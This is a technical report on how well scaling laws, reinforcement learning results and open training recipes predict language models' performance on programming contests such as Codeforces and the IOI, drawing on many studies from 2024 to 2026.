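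Schaeffer and colleagues were surprised that reference solutions worked at all, since a model can reach the right answer in a huge number of ways. This is a bigger concern for contest problems, where two correct programs may use entirely different algorithms. It is an open question whether one human solution per problem would be enough to predict a model's solve rate on contest problems.

They also proved how the first two formulas are related. If a developer always splits compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the second formula turns into the first, with

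1/α = 1/β + 1/γ

If compute is split badly between model size and training data, the pass rate is lower than the compute formula predicts, and if the imbalance persists, the shortfall grows as models get larger. Compute alone therefore predicts pass rates more reliably for a family of models with balanced training. AlphaCode's models did not have balanced training, since the largest had far too few tokens for its size.

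For a single attempt, the fitted E was about 2 in the compute formula and 3.87 in the formula with parameters and tokens, which implies that no amount of scale would raise pass@1 above about 14% or 2%, respectively. Later models solve nearly all GSM8K problems, so these ceilings can at most describe models trained like Pythia. Someone using similar fits to forecast performance on contest problems could easily mistake the limit of one training recipe for a limit on language models.

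### Predictions across model families

Each of these forecasts covers one family of models trained with the same recipe. People outside a laboratory usually have a few models from each of many families, and often don't know how much compute was used to train them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier approach to benchmark forecasts for ignoring systematic differences between families.

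*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed using public benchmark scores in place of compute. The researchers collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including HumanEval, and looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the scores. Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation. The first is a general average, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

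Within a family, these combined scores rise log-linearly with compute, but the slopes differ widely between families. For each tenfold increase in compute, the general score rose by 0.58 for CodeLlama and 0.19 for StarCoder, both of which were built for code. StarCoder would need about a thousand times more compute to make the gain that CodeLlama makes with ten times more. A single curve of scores against compute would obscure this difference.

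To predict a new task, Ruan and colleagues use

ln(Q / (1 − Q)) = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b

Q is the expected score on the task, S₁ to S₃ are the model's combined scores, and the researchers estimate the weights w and the constant b from weaker models. The resulting curve is S-shaped. On two-digit multiplication, its forecasts for stronger models had a typical error of about 10 points, compared with 35 for a curve based on compute. On unscrambling words, the errors were 6 and 11 points, respectively. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also describes these laws as more accurate than laws based on compute or parameter count.

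Ruan and colleagues also registered forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newly released models, which provides stronger evidence than a backtest. They report that the curves still predicted the scores accurately, including the score of Llama 3.1 405B.

This study uses programming scores mainly to predict other abilities. HumanEval had the largest weight in forecasts of how well models act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. To forecast contest results, one could replace Q with a solve rate and fit the weights to models that already solve some of the problems. But the forecast would work only if the same relationship held for the new models. Ruan and colleagues mostly used simple prompting, and they list fine-tuning and heavier computation at answer time, both of which AlphaCode relied on, as cases that still need study.

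## OpenAI o1 and o3, 2024 to 2025: gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, part of a new line of models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1 a Codeforces rating of 1673, compared with 808 for GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. By the formula for problem difficulty, a contestant rated 808 has about a 2% chance of solving "Backspace", and one rated 1673 has a 73% chance. The gain came from reinforcement learning (RL), which was not an input to any of the curves for Codex, AlphaCode or GPT-4.

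### Learning from test results

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own answers and learns from how well they score, instead of learning to predict human text. OpenAI has not published its method, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one.

The model writes 16 answers to the same problem. For a coding problem, a checker runs each program on a set of tests and gives it +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. The training software then subtracts the group's average score from each score. If 4 of the 16 programs are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct answer gets +1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The software adjusts the model to make the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

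Each answer contains long reasoning, called a chain of thought, followed by the program. The tests check only the program, but the adjustment applies to the reasoning too. Habits that tend to lead to correct programs therefore become more common, even if nobody wrote examples of them. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

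Contest problems suit this training because a computer can mark millions of attempts without human help. They also cover a wide range of difficulty, which matters because the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers in a group get the same score. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups will contain a correct answer. RL therefore teaches it little from very hard problems, and works best on those it already solves occasionally. Very easy problems also teach it little, so Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem that the model solved on at least 90% of attempts.

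### Codeforces ratings from 808 to 2724

For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI tested its models on Codeforces contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, after their training data ended. It also searched for signs that the models had seen the problems in training. Each system could submit ten programs per problem.

| System | Main change | Rating |
|---|---|---|
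| GPT-4o | No training in long reasoning | 808 |
| o1-preview | RL for reasoning | 1258 |
| o1 | Further training | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | More RL on coding problems | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with a filter | Discards programs that fail the public examples | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with full selection | Also groups and ranks the programs | 2214 |
| o3, early version | Much more RL, with learned ranking | 2724 |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics. Additional reinforcement learning on coding raised its rating by 134 points. Its full selection method, which resembles AlphaCode's, then added 407 points without changing the model, almost as much as the 415-point difference between o1-preview and o1. A curve of rating against training compute would therefore be misleading unless every system on it chose its submissions the same way.

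They did not. OpenAI presents o3 as a model that no longer needs selection rules written by people, but its rating of 2724 still relied on many attempts. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 answers, and a learned scoring function chose which to submit. The paper lists how many answers were correct for each of the 102 problems, which makes it possible to calculate what the extra attempts were worth:

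| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by o3 |
|---|---|
| One | 45% |
| Ten, chosen at random | 61% |
| Ten, chosen by the scoring function | 72% |
| All 1,162 | 77% |

The scoring function was very good at selecting correct programs. Of the 79 problems for which o3 generated at least one correct program, it solved 73 within ten submissions. On one problem with a difficulty of 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but the first submission was one of them.

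Difficulty still made a large difference. o3 solved 37 of the 38 problems with a difficulty below 2000, 20 of 22 from 2000 to 2400, 13 of 18 from 2500 to 2900, and 3 of 24 at 3000 or above. Surprisingly, two of the problems it failed had difficulties of only 1900 and 2000, yet none of the 1,162 programs solved them. Those figures may understate how hard the problems were. Each was the last problem in its contest, and in nine of the ten other contests with a listed last problem, that problem had a difficulty of at least 3200.

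### How o3 checked its own programs

Both o1 and o3 could run code while reasoning. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. If the answers differed, at least one program was wrong. For "Backspace", the slow program could try every combination of typing and deleting.

In one example from the paper, o3 generated random strings of one to four letters, using only a and b, then ran both programs on them and compared the answers. It found no mismatch and reported that the tests had passed. OpenAI's engineers had built part of this process into o1-ioi by hand, in the step that groups programs by their outputs. They report that o3's checking strategy emerged from RL.

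This kind of check catches many wrong answers, but a test on four-letter strings can't show whether a program will finish in time on 100,000 letters. Both programs could also be based on the same misunderstanding of the problem. Still, such checks help explain why longer reasoning improves contest results, since the model can use the extra computation to find and fix an error before submitting.

### The 2024 olympiad

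The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives partial credit. Each problem is divided into several subtasks, often easier versions of the full problem, which are scored separately. In 2024, the six problems were worth 600 points in total, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
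| o1-ioi, full selection | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. The score of 362.14, which is an upper limit like pass@k, shows that enough of its programs were correct for a gold medal, but the system couldn't identify them.

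OpenAI ran o3 on the same problems after the contest. It had o3 generate about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. Even with this crude rule, o3 beat the score o1-ioi got when allowed 10,000 submissions. This version of o3 was newer than the one in the Codeforces test, with more recent training data, though OpenAI says that the data ended before the olympiad and that a search found none of the problems in it. A run done after the contest is still weaker evidence than a live one.

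### A missing term in the earlier curves

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, considers GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1. If o1 was GPT-4o with additional RL, both models have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining data. The Chinchilla law uses only those two inputs, so it predicts the same loss for both models. Any formula that converts loss into a contest rating must then give them the same rating, but GPT-4o was rated 808 and o1 was rated 1673.

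Including reinforcement learning in total training compute would hardly help explain the gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this stage most likely added less than 20% to training compute. If −ln(pass rate) halves with every tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier GPT-4 example, a 20% increase raises a pass rate of 10% to only 11.3%.

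Epoch AI also estimated how much extra pretraining would have matched the gains from the new method. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier GPT models against their training compute, then used the curve to calculate how much compute would match o1's score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's training compute. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. These figures are rough, partly because reasoning models also use far more computation when they answer. None of the tests used contest problems, so the equivalent for a Codeforces rating is unknown.

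A forecaster in 2023 could have added a term for reinforcement learning to the formula, but would have had no results from models like o1 for estimating its size.

### The published compute curves are for mathematics

When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. This trend makes progress predictable only in the weak sense that more computation helps. OpenAI published curves showing how much it helps only for AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students.

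The philosopher Toby Ord measured the slopes on these charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* For o1, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. A later chart combined o1 and o3 and used another version of the exam. It showed a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, nearly the same slope. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score more, from about 20% to 80%.

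These charts are good evidence that RL gains on one exam were regular over a long range. But OpenAI published them after training, without an earlier forecast. The trend also can't stay linear much longer, because another tenfold increase at the same slope would take the score from 88% to 103.5%, above the maximum of 100%.

There is no comparable chart for contests. Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark. The closest thing to a test-time curve for Codeforces comes from o3-mini, a smaller model with three levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that its rating rose with each level, reaching 2073 at the highest, but the ratings can't be plotted against compute because the levels are labeled only "low", "medium" and "high".

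The ratings of o1 and o3 aren't enough to determine how ratings scale with training compute, because the models differ in too many other ways. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts o3's training compute at ten times o1's, and argues that this almost certainly refers to RL. The rating rose by 1051 points from o1 to o3, so a log-linear forecast for the next tenfold increase would be 3775. But o1 had no selection method comparable to o3's. Starting from o1-ioi with full selection, the rise is only 510 points, which gives a forecast of 3234. That comparison has its own problem, because o1-ioi had more RL than o1 and OpenAI has not published how much. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes either, and o3 may have started from a different pretrained model.

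Ratings may be convenient to forecast. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that an Elo-type score for RL-trained agents rose log-linearly with training compute, even where their average reward did not change smoothly. The trend extrapolated reliably over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. To try the same with o1 and o3, researchers would need the compute figures that OpenAI has kept private.

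Even an accurate curve of performance against compute would not be enough to forecast progress by date, because compute may not keep growing at the same rate. RL began on such a small scale that developers could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Ord calculates that once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. He expected inexpensive RL scaling to end after one or two more tenfold increases. Epoch AI also expected growth in RL compute to slow, from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year, perhaps within a year of its 2025 estimate. It added that suitable training problems could run short, but that better data and methods might keep progress fast even as compute growth slowed.

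### Do RL gains follow a fitted curve?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip, to find out whether early results from an RL run could predict later ones. They fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed and C is RL compute. R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B controls how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

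For their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the results leveled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same early results predicted a ceiling of 100%.

The backtest succeeded, but it was easier than the figure of 100,000 GPU-hours suggests. With the researchers' reported constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and would reach 98% after 100,000. The curve's more useful prediction was that little gain remained. The remaining rise was at most about three percentage points, so a forecaster who assumed no further improvement would also have come close.

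A curve also applies to only one training recipe. In one comparison, more precisely storing the numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes became unstable and stopped following their curves. One of these, based on the Chinese company DeepSeek's method, broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A recipe that looks better early on can end up with a lower ceiling, as happened when the researchers trained on smaller batches of problems. Three runs with the same stable recipe had ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other, so chance alone doesn't explain these differences.

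Model size still mattered. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a fitted ceiling of 71% and passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used. Two different models aren't enough to show how RL gains change with size, though, and Khatri and colleagues left a law that combines pretraining, model size and RL data for future work.

### Programming problems are harder to forecast

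Most of those runs used only mathematics, but one trained the model on mathematics and coding together. The coding problems came from DeepCoder, a collection that draws heavily on programming contests. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each subject:

| Subject | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours for half the gain | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.5% | 2,896 | 2.05 |
| Coding | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 |

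Coding improved sooner than mathematics but approached its ceiling more slowly. Going from half of the total gain to 90% takes about 7.5 times the compute for coding and three times for mathematics. The later results stayed close to the fitted curve for both subjects. This close fit is the most direct evidence that RL gains on contest-like problems can be predicted, although it comes from one run of one model and the test problems resembled the training problems. The researchers also plotted the model's results on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent problems from contest sites, but their main fits use problems held back from the training collections. They didn't calculate a Codeforces rating or fit separate curves to easy and hard problems.

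In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tried to forecast results on other kinds of problems. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a log-linear curve and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice as much compute.

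Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart, so the early results gave little indication of which formula to choose. After that, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the copy trained on both subjects began to level off and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores. The better formula depended on the training problems. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable over this short range, but the researchers called those for coding and planning "more brittle".

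The same study measured performance on contest problems directly, using AlphaCode's CodeContests collection. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, RL raised the share solved for one copy and lowered it for the other, although their training differed only in the 5,000 coding problems. A higher first-attempt success rate did not reliably mean that more problems could be solved after many attempts.

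To look for an explanation, the researchers compared the methods used by the original model and the mathematics-trained copy on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, with the largest drops on coding tests. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the original model tried three methods, while all 16 answers from the trained copy used the same one, a search through sorted values. Concentrating on a good method raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but if that method is wrong for a problem, many more attempts may all fail in the same way.

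RL narrowed the range, but about 13% of the trained copy's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods may have been rare in the original model rather than absent, since 16 answers can easily miss a method that appears once in a hundred attempts. Either way, more RL changes which problems benefit from extra attempts, so a pass@k curve measured before RL may not hold afterwards.

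## Open training recipes, 2025 to 2026: what size, problem sets and reasoning length each add

OpenAI has kept most details of o1 and o3 private, so outsiders can't tell how much model size, training problems and longer reasoning each contributed to their performance. Other groups have described their training recipes in much more detail, and some changed one factor at a time.

### Longer reasoning during training

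Seed-OSS-36B is an open model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, fine-tuned it on about 6,000 worked answers and then trained it with RL on about 10,000 contest problems. They tested it on AetherCode, a set of 456 hard problems from events such as the IOI.

As RL went on, the model's answers got longer, and its solve rate rose log-linearly with their average length in tokens. The paper gives no slope, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The model solved about 20% of the problems before RL and about 33% when progress stopped, at an average of 70,000 tokens per answer. If the answers started at around 20,000 tokens, where the training curve begins, the solve rate rose about 24 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, or 7 points per doubling.

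This trend is of limited use for forecasting because nobody set the answer length in advance. The same training made the answers longer and the model better, so the trend doesn't prove that length caused the improvement. A forecaster would also have to predict how long the answers will get. Zhang and colleagues describe the trend as a regularity of their own setup and use it to compare recipes early, before paying for a full run.

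The researchers found two changes that shifted the line, one of them to the token limit. Originally, a correct answer earned the full reward if it was just under 90,000 tokens and nothing if it was longer. Replacing this fixed limit with a random one between 60,000 and 90,000 made the line steeper. A correct answer of 75,000 tokens then earns the reward half the time, so training favours shorter answers well before the old limit.

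The other change was to train the model first to judge programs. It read about 160,000 programs from earlier runs and learned to predict which were correct. Among the programs it approved, the share that were correct rose from 78% to 89%. This training alone raised its solve rate from about 20% to 26%, before any RL on writing programs. After the usual RL, it reached about 38% with answers of around 70,000 tokens, compared with 33% without the extra stage. By the rough slope above, gaining those 5 points through length alone would take about 60% more tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 120,000 tokens, the model kept improving along the same line.

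Training with even longer answers soon took too much compute. The model refers back to all the earlier tokens for every new one, so this part of the computation quadruples when the answer doubles in length. When answers averaged 100,000 tokens, one training step took about four hours on 256 AI chips. Since most runs covered 16 problems per step, a single pass through the 10,000 training problems would take more than three months at that speed.

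### Longer reasoning after training

Zhang and colleagues therefore spread the reasoning over many shorter answers. The model writes a program, judges it eight times, and rewrites it if any verdict is negative. It can repeat this for up to 16 rounds, and up to 16 of these chains can run in parallel. The system submits the program with the most positive verdicts. The researchers trained a version of the model on this whole procedure.

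| Average tokens per problem | Solve rate | Gain per tenfold increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 34% | |
| 160,000 | 49% | 35 points |
| 500,000 | 55% | 12 points |
| 7.6 million | 61% | 5 points |

The first gains are large, and the score at 160,000 tokens already exceeds the 46% that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored at its high reasoning setting. Later gains fall well short of a log-linear forecast from the first two rows, which would give an impossible 108% at 7.6 million tokens.

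Choosing the right program was one obstacle. In a separate test with an early version, eight independent attempts included a correct program for 54% of problems, but using the model's verdicts to choose among them yielded a correct program for only 48%. More verdicts per program helped only modestly.

RL also increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model solved about 73%, compared with 57% to 59% for versions not yet trained with RL on coding. Cheng and colleagues had found mixed results on whether RL has this effect.

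### The effect of the token limit

Published gains from training can depend heavily on how long the model is allowed to write. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with RL on 24,000 contest problems. After four days on 48 chips, pass@1 on LiveCodeBench had risen from 60.8% to 67.9%. With a limit of about 40,000 tokens per answer, the trained model scored 63.4%, a gain of 2.6 points. The other 4.5 points came from raising the limit to about 80,000. The report lists exactly 60.79% for the original model at both limits, which suggests that the team measured it only once. If they did so at the shorter limit, some of the 7-point gain may have been available without any RL.

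A test with a smaller model shows how large this effect can be. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, tested Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning and RL on contest problems:

| Token limit | Original model | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 39.7% | 65.6% |
| 80,000 | 63.1% | 67.3% |

Training added 26 points at the shorter token limit and only 4 at the longer one, so much of the apparent gain in skill probably came from learning to finish answers within the limit. Anyone who fits a curve to results from different token limits could easily attribute this effect to training data or model size.

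### Two Nvidia models at the olympiad

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) specialised two of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models for contests. For each token, Nano uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, and Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

The team collected 22,000 problems from practice sites and two decades of contests. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote reasoning traces for them (answers that include the full chain of thought). The student models, Nano and Ultra, then learned to imitate these traces.

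These are the scores on the six problems of IOI 2025, out of 600. The first three rows allow one attempt per problem.

| Stage | Nano, 30 billion | Ultra, 550 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 280 | 304 |
| After RL on contest problems | 291 | Not done |
| With iterative refinement | 468 | 502 |

A gold medal required 438.3 points. Fine-tuning added 150 points to Nano's score, and RL added only 11. Applying RL to the original Nano without fine-tuning raised its score by 19 points, to about 149.

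Refinement added much more than RL did. In each round, the system writes up to 200 programs per problem and submits ten that differ from one another. The olympiad's server returns a score for each subtask. The model then receives these scores and several of its earlier programs, chooses an unsolved subtask and tries again. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions the rules allow.

Ultra led Nano by 143 points before contest training and by 13 after it. After the first round of refinement, Ultra trailed Nano, 344 points to 361, but after five rounds it led by 34. Ultra seems to have made better use of the feedback in later rounds.

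Each of these gaps reflects differences in training as well as size. Nano made three passes over 1.2 million traces, while Ultra made one pass over 478,000, so Nano saw about 7.5 times as many examples, counting repeats. Only Nano had RL on contest problems, because RL on Ultra would have taken too much compute. But Ultra started from a version that had already been through more general RL. Since these differences don't all favour the same model, correcting for them could widen or narrow the gaps.

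The choice of teacher affected single-attempt scores more than the size gap between Ultra and Nano did. Training Ultra on traces from a stronger model, GLM-5.2, raised its score from 50.7% to 59.4% of the available points. This gain of 52 points is four times Ultra's lead over Nano.

### IOI 2026

The team ran the GLM-5.2 version of Ultra during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems became public. It had the same time limit, 50 submissions per problem and ban on internet access as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

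Storing the model's numbers at lower precision and having it predict several tokens at a time made it 3.7 times faster but cut its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%. This was a deliberate trade for more attempts. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, and the system ran them on generated tests to choose ten.

The run was unofficial, and the olympiad did not supervise it. It kept to the human contestants' time limit but used up to 760 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, so the resources were not equal. Luck also played some part. In five later runs with the standard refinement procedure, scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The lowest would have fallen just short of the best human score.

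Scores from different years shouldn't be plotted on one curve. The gold threshold fell by 77 points between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that people found the 2026 problems harder. Yet the system scored higher on them than Ultra had on the 2025 set. The better teacher probably explains part of the rise, but the problems may also have suited the model.

### The same training data at three sizes

A cleaner size comparison comes from Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write 736,712 Python answers to 28,904 contest problems, then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on them. These are the pass@1 scores:

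| Model | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, hard problems only | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.3% | 18.0% | 18.1% |
| 14 billion | 59.4% | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 61.7% | 30.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 65.6% | 37.4% | 26.2% |

The gain from size shrinks quickly. A log-linear forecast from the two smaller models predicts that the largest will score 69% on LiveCodeBench and 30% on CodeContests, which is 7 and 6 points too high. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which introduced a larger collection of contest problems from Microsoft, reports LiveCodeBench scores of 40.1%, 57.3% and 62.5% for Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The same kind of forecast is 2.5 points too high for the 14-billion-parameter model.

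The teacher model may explain part of the bend. Both failed forecasts for the 32-billion-parameter model were above DeepSeek-R1's scores, and a student that only imitates its teacher has limited room to surpass it. The Nemotron models also scored below their teachers on IOI 2025 with a single attempt. But both beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LiveCodeBench Pro, so the teacher's score isn't a strict limit. A curve fitted to students of one teacher could still bend for reasons largely unrelated to model size.

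Better data can also make up for a much smaller model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200,000 newer problems and reached 60.3% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 61.7% of the 32-billion-parameter model above. Their teacher models were also newer, so the problems alone don't explain the result.

### More problems or more answers?

Wu and colleagues varied the number of training problems, using one answer to each. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 43.7% with 32,000 problems to 62.7% with 200,000, or about 24 points per tenfold increase. Their main results list 60.3% for the largest set, so a couple of points may be noise. More problems also meant more training, so the gain reflects both.

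One experiment separated the effect of new problems from that of extra answers by keeping the total at 64,000 examples. Training on 64,000 problems with one answer each worked best, followed by 16,000 problems with four answers each, then 8,000 with eight. AlphaCode's data curve had also shown more benefit from new problems than from new solutions. Ahmad and colleagues likewise saw their largest gains when they added new, varied and difficult problems, and their scores were still rising at 736,712 examples.

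The difficulty of training problems can matter more than whether the answers are correct. Ahmad and colleagues tested the programs in about 445,000 of their examples, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on different subsets. The model scored 47.0% on LiveCodeBench after training on 151,000 correct answers, 52.3% after training on the same number of wrong answers, and 54.1% after training on the full set. The wrong answers came from harder problems, and the model apparently still learned something useful from their reasoning. On CodeContests, the scores were nearly equal, at 15.3% with the correct answers and 15.5% with the wrong ones.

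Correctness still matters. Wu and colleagues compared unchecked and checked answers to the same 64,000 problems, and the checked answers raised the score from 47.0% to 53.4%. Filtering seems to help when it finds a better answer to the same problem, but to hurt when it removes hard problems.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

In RL, the model needs problems it can solve some of the time. In *DRIVE*, a Tencent study, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried several problem sets on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Their best recipe began with about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty. It then moved to the 72 hardest problems in a set of 175, then the 50 hardest and finally the 25 hardest.

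| Problems used for RL | LiveCodeBench, 166 problems | LeetCode, 32 problems | Codeforces, 33 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| All 175, no filtering | 50.6% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| The 9,000 only | 67.6% | 59.2% | 10.2% |
| The hard problems only | 63.6% | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| The 9,000, then the hard ones | 69.9% | 65.3% | 18.2% |
| The same, with 109 more hard problems | 71.2% | 67.8% | 18.8% |

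Training on the 9,000 mixed problems raised the LiveCodeBench score by 7 points but did not improve the Codeforces score, where the problems were harder. Adding fewer than a hundred hard problems then raised scores on all three tests.

The Codeforces gain is small in absolute terms. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a 58% improvement, but on 33 problems it means solving about six instead of four. The 109 additional hard problems raised the number solved by 0.2. The pattern recurred on a much larger internal model, where the Codeforces score fell from 15.5% to 12.3% after the first stage and rose to 19.4% after the second.

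The second stage used harder problems and more attempts at each, at least 64 instead of 8. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has an 8% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 47% chance in 64. The extra attempts may explain why the hard problems were useful. Even so, training doesn't improve results on every problem. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on just four problems, its success rate rose from around 20% to 80% within 60 steps on two of them, but stayed at 12.5% on another.

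### How many contest problems exist?

If new problems help most, the supply matters. The count depends on what a training method needs from each problem.

| Collection | Problems |
|---|---|
| rStar-Coder, everything collected | 57,215 |
| rStar-Coder, without duplicates and with a known solution | 37,754 |
| OpenCodeReasoning, without exact duplicates | 28,904 |
| NousCoder-14B | 24,000 |
| Nemotron-3, for fine-tuning | 22,000 |
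| Nemotron-3, for RL | 3,219 |

These collections overlap heavily because they draw on the same websites, so their sizes can't be added. The last row is small because RL needs tests that are reliable and quick to run. The number of useful problems is smaller still, because a model learns nothing from those it always solves. Qwen3-14B already solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 NousCoder problems on every attempt.

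Nous Research concludes that its set covers a large part of the contest problems that are readily available with tests, and that the whole internet holds roughly the same order of magnitude. The other counts support this. Codeforces, with weekly contests, adds at most about 500 problems a year, so it would need more than 70 years to double the 37,754 in rStar-Coder. Other sites add more, but human-written problems alone cannot supply the tenfold increase that each step on a log-linear curve requires.

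The shortage of problems has not stopped progress so far. Nvidia's system beat every human at IOI 2026 after training on 22,000 problems. Better teacher models, many reasoning traces per problem and heavy test-time compute made up for the small number.

### Synthetic problems

Language models can also write new contest problems. *rStar-Coder* gave GPT-4o a human-written problem with its solution and asked for a new problem that tests similar skills. It then had another model write several solutions to each new problem, ran them on many inputs, and kept the problem only if most of the solutions agreed on all the outputs. Of 1.57 million generated problems, 380,560 passed, ten times the number of human-written problems it started from.

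*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training problems that a model wrote in three ways: from ideas in computer science papers, from a list of 1,000 algorithms, and by combining pairs of existing problems.

*QueST* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled evidence that synthetic problems help. The researchers trained a model to write difficult problems, then compared its problems with human-written ones, using the same teacher and the same 8-billion-parameter student. The second test below comes from the USA Computing Olympiad.

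| Training problems | Examples | LiveCodeBench | USA Computing Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 human-written, four answers each | 112,000 | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| 100,000 synthetic, one answer each | 100,000 | 59.4% | 43.5% |
| Both | 212,000 | 65.2% | 49.9% |

The synthetic set gave better results than the human-written set with slightly fewer examples. Combining the two did better still, although some of that gain must come from having twice as much data. The synthetic set also had more than three times as many problems, so the comparison doesn't show that a synthetic problem is as good as a human-written one.

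Wu and colleagues compared training on synthetic and human-written problems. A model trained on 25,000 synthetic problems scored 52.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 53.6% for one trained on 28,000 human-written problems and a similar number of tokens. The synthetic set gave better results on hard problems (27.7% against 21.8%) but much worse results on easy ones (82.0% against 95.2%). The synthetic answers came from newer teacher models, so these scores may somewhat overstate the quality of the synthetic problems. Synthetic problems gave clearly better results only when the researchers used 200,000 of them, so their main advantage seems to be that developers can make more.

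Quality is a weakness of synthetic problems. When Wu and colleagues had people check 150 of theirs, about 10% were not well defined, and 12.7% of the chosen solutions were wrong. Such errors do more damage in RL, where a wrong test result directly rewards a wrong program.

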